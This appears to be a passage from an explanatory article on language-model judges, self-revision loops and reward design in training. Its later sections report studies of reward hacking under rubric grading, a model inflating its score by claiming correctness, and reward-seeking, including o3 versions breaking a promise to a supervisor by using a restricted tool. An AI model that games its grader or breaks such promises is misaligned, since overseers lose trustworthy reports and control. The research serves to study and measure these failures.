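| A true list of the unmet requirements | 90% | 13 |

Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. The models still had the original instruction when they revised, so asking them to try again helped a little. When they also had a report from the judge that hadn't been given the instruction, they fixed 90 problems, compared with 98 without a report, and broke about six times as many requirements that they had already met. The report had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements. It had not mentioned the other 146, which broke as a side effect of other changes, like the word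 limit in the Harwick example.

False complaints do so much damage because most of a decent draft is already right, and the better the draft, the fewer false complaints it takes to make revision a net loss. The responses met about 1,400 requirements and failed about 265. The revision fixed a third of the failures but broke a quarter of the successes, a large net loss because there were five times as many successes. At that rate of repair, the loop would have produced a net gain only if it had broken fewer than about 6.5% of the requirements already met.

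A judge that can't see any of the instruction is an extreme case. In practice, a judge often sees the user's request but not the rules the developer has set elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues imitated this on 300 of the responses by removing the requirements on format, length and wording from the request shown to the judge. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points after one revision, but it rose by about 6 points when the models received no report.

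### Why the loss grows with each round

On the same 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues also ran the loop for three rounds, with a new report each time.

| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the instruction | 85.1% | 73.1% | 70.6% | 68.3% |
| Judge with the instruction | 85.1% | 89.9% | 92.4% | 92.6% |

When a judge can see the instruction, it finds fewer faults as the response improves, so the changes become smaller. A judge that can't see the instruction can't detect when a response already meets the requirements, or when its last report led the model to break one. It keeps reporting faults, and each rewrite risks breaking more of the requirements that the response still meets.

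Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the judge more of the instruction worked much better. When the judge saw a random 63% of the requirements, the loop gained 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.8 it gained with all of them.

A score alone, which doesn't show what to change, was also poor feedback. When the judge that could see the instruction returned only a number from 1 to 5, the share of requirements met rose by 3.6 points. Asking for a revision without any report raised it by 5.9 points.

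### When revising is itself the problem

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 300 questions from HaluEval and 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with Llama writing and revising the answers. The table shows the share of answers that were correct.

| | HaluEval questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source or problem | 73% | 85% |
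| Judge with the source or problem | 78% | 86% |
| No report, just a request to revise | 74% | 69% |
| A true report of whether the answer was wrong | 81% | 91% |

On arithmetic, the plain request to revise did more harm than any report, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a word limit by rereading the instruction, but has no new information against which to check a finished sum, so a request to revise mainly leads it to change a correct answer. On HaluEval, the judge without the source did no worse than the plain request to revise, within the margin of error, so the loss there may come from the act of revising itself.

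Giving Gemini the source or problem did not make its reports reliably useful on these two tasks. With the same material, Claude Haiku 4.5's reports raised the share of correct answers by 15.7 points on HaluEval and 5.7 on arithmetic. Without it, they also lowered the results on all three tasks. Developers therefore need to give the judge the source or problem and check that most of its complaints are true. The revising models were small, and a stronger one might ignore more of the false complaints.

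### A loop that people liked

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a loop for summaries. The judge and the summariser both have the source document, so both can check the facts. The judge rates each summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explains each score in a sentence or two. If any score is below 4, the summariser receives the scores and explanations and tries again, up to three times.

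The paper's headline gain of "up to 33% in factual accuracy" is a rise from 3 to 4 on the five-point scale, not a one-third reduction in errors. It applies only to summaries that started with a low score. Across all summaries, no average score rose by more than 0.5%, because most summaries scored well the first time.

The scores appear to come from the same kind of judge that ran the loop. That makes the gain nearly automatic, because the loop takes summaries that this judge scored below 4 and has them rewritten until they score 4. If no version reaches 4, the loop returns the one with the best scores. Suppose the judge misreads the Harwick article and marks the summary down for not saying that the buses will run until 2030. If the summariser changes the correct date to 2030, the accuracy score rises even though the date is now wrong.

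Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to compare the first and final summaries of 90 documents, without telling them which was which. This is better evidence because the judge had no part in the comparison. People preferred the final summary 89% of the time overall and 97% for coverage, but only 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. The loop seems to have been better at adding missing content than at correcting mistakes.

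This result is hard to reconcile with the scores. If most summaries passed the first time, the loop should have left them unchanged, and people would have been comparing identical texts. Perhaps every summary in the human test had been revised, but Nguyen and colleagues don't explain this. They also didn't test a plain request to revise, so part of the improvement may have come from giving the summariser a second attempt.

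### Training on a score

A revision loop changes one text at a time, while training changes how a model writes from then on. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program, which can be a language-model judge, gives each one a score called the "reward". Training then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Before such judges were common, researchers used reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of texts to predict which text people will prefer. In 2020, researchers trained a summariser with a reward model, and people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written reference summaries. But when the researchers pushed the training further, they saw over-optimisation, where the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell.

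*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cause with a simple sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores largely average out over thousands of answers, but bias doesn't. If a judge scores longer answers slightly higher, a model trained on those scores can get more reward by adding paragraphs, which is easier than writing better ones. A bias too small to matter when a developer compares two systems can have a large effect in training, because the model keeps moving towards whatever raises the score.

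The score can also become less accurate as training proceeds. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the answers of the model being trained gradually stop resembling those the reward model learned from. As this happens, they retrain the reward model without collecting more human labels. They do this by giving more weight to the old examples that are most like the new answers.

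### Rewarding faithfulness without rewarding silence

A developer who wants faithful summaries might use the share of supported claims as the reward. But a text can get a perfect score by saying very little, so training would favour short, empty summaries.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a term for detail. With *F* as the number of supported claims and *T* as the number of all claims, the main part of its reward is

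*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*)

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The paper uses this for long answers to questions, but it works the same way for summaries. Adding 1 to *T* avoids division by zero and also makes a single safe claim worth less. The table applies the formula to three Harwick summaries, using natural logarithms.

| Summary | Share supported | Reward with λ = 0.1 | Reward with λ = 0.5 |
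|---|---|---|---|
| One vague claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Three claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| Seven claims, five supported | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.52 |

The vague summary comes last with either weight. With the smaller weight, the accurate three-claim summary scores highest, but with the larger one, the model scores higher by writing seven claims and getting two wrong. By choosing λ, the developer therefore decides how many errors to accept for more detail.

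The detail term counts claims regardless of whether they matter, so a model could raise its score by adding trivia. The full reward therefore has a third term, a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, which is closer to the coverage scores described earlier. It also rewards general quality and penalises excessive length.

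A smaller repeat of the first method produced only about a tenth of the published gains. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) trained a model for 400 steps with this kind of reward. The share of supported claims rose by 1.1 percentage points on biographies and 2.8 on a second set of questions, but the answers became less detailed. The run may have been too short, since only 60% of the answers to the second set used the format that the reward required.

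### Training on a rubric

For medical or scientific questions, a developer can give the judge a separate rubric for each question and use the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model this way, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models that took no part in the training then graded its answers with the same rubrics.

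With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the three outside judges' score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues found that all three outside judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had just started to mark as met early in the medical training, and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic. If a criterion requires both the vote count and the reason for closing the pool, a judge might accept a summary that gives only the reason.

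A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside judges compare answers to the medical questions from before and after the model was trained with the stronger judge. The outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Their seven-point ratings without the rubrics show what had changed.

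| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the rubrics caused these changes. They ran each training set-up only once. The outside judges are also language models, so people might have liked the longer answers more.

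A model can also raise its score by praising its own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers produced after training scored well by claiming to be correct. When a judge graded the answers again with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new instructions may have made the judge stricter in other ways, but a fall that large means the original score was a poor measure of the answers' quality.

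Developers can catch some of this by keeping a second judge out of the training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family graded the model every 20 steps. The scores it gave rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept improving. A developer who watched only the training judge would have had no reason to stop. To counter this, the paper leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model can't keep adapting to the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins.

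### Learning what the grader wants

Beyond exploiting one judge's faults, a model may also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4.

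Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that tries to do the task well whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished no matter what.

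*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The paper reports how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
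|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted than the earlier version's did. On coding style, the later versions also sided with the grader more often, but their preferences among other authorities changed much less.

If a summariser learned the same habit, it would stay faithful to the source only while it believed its judge rewarded faithfulness. A high score from that judge could not rule out the habit, because the summariser would be trying to earn that score. The experiments used coding and honesty tests on models without safety training, so they don't show how common the habit is in released models or whether training on summary scores produces it.
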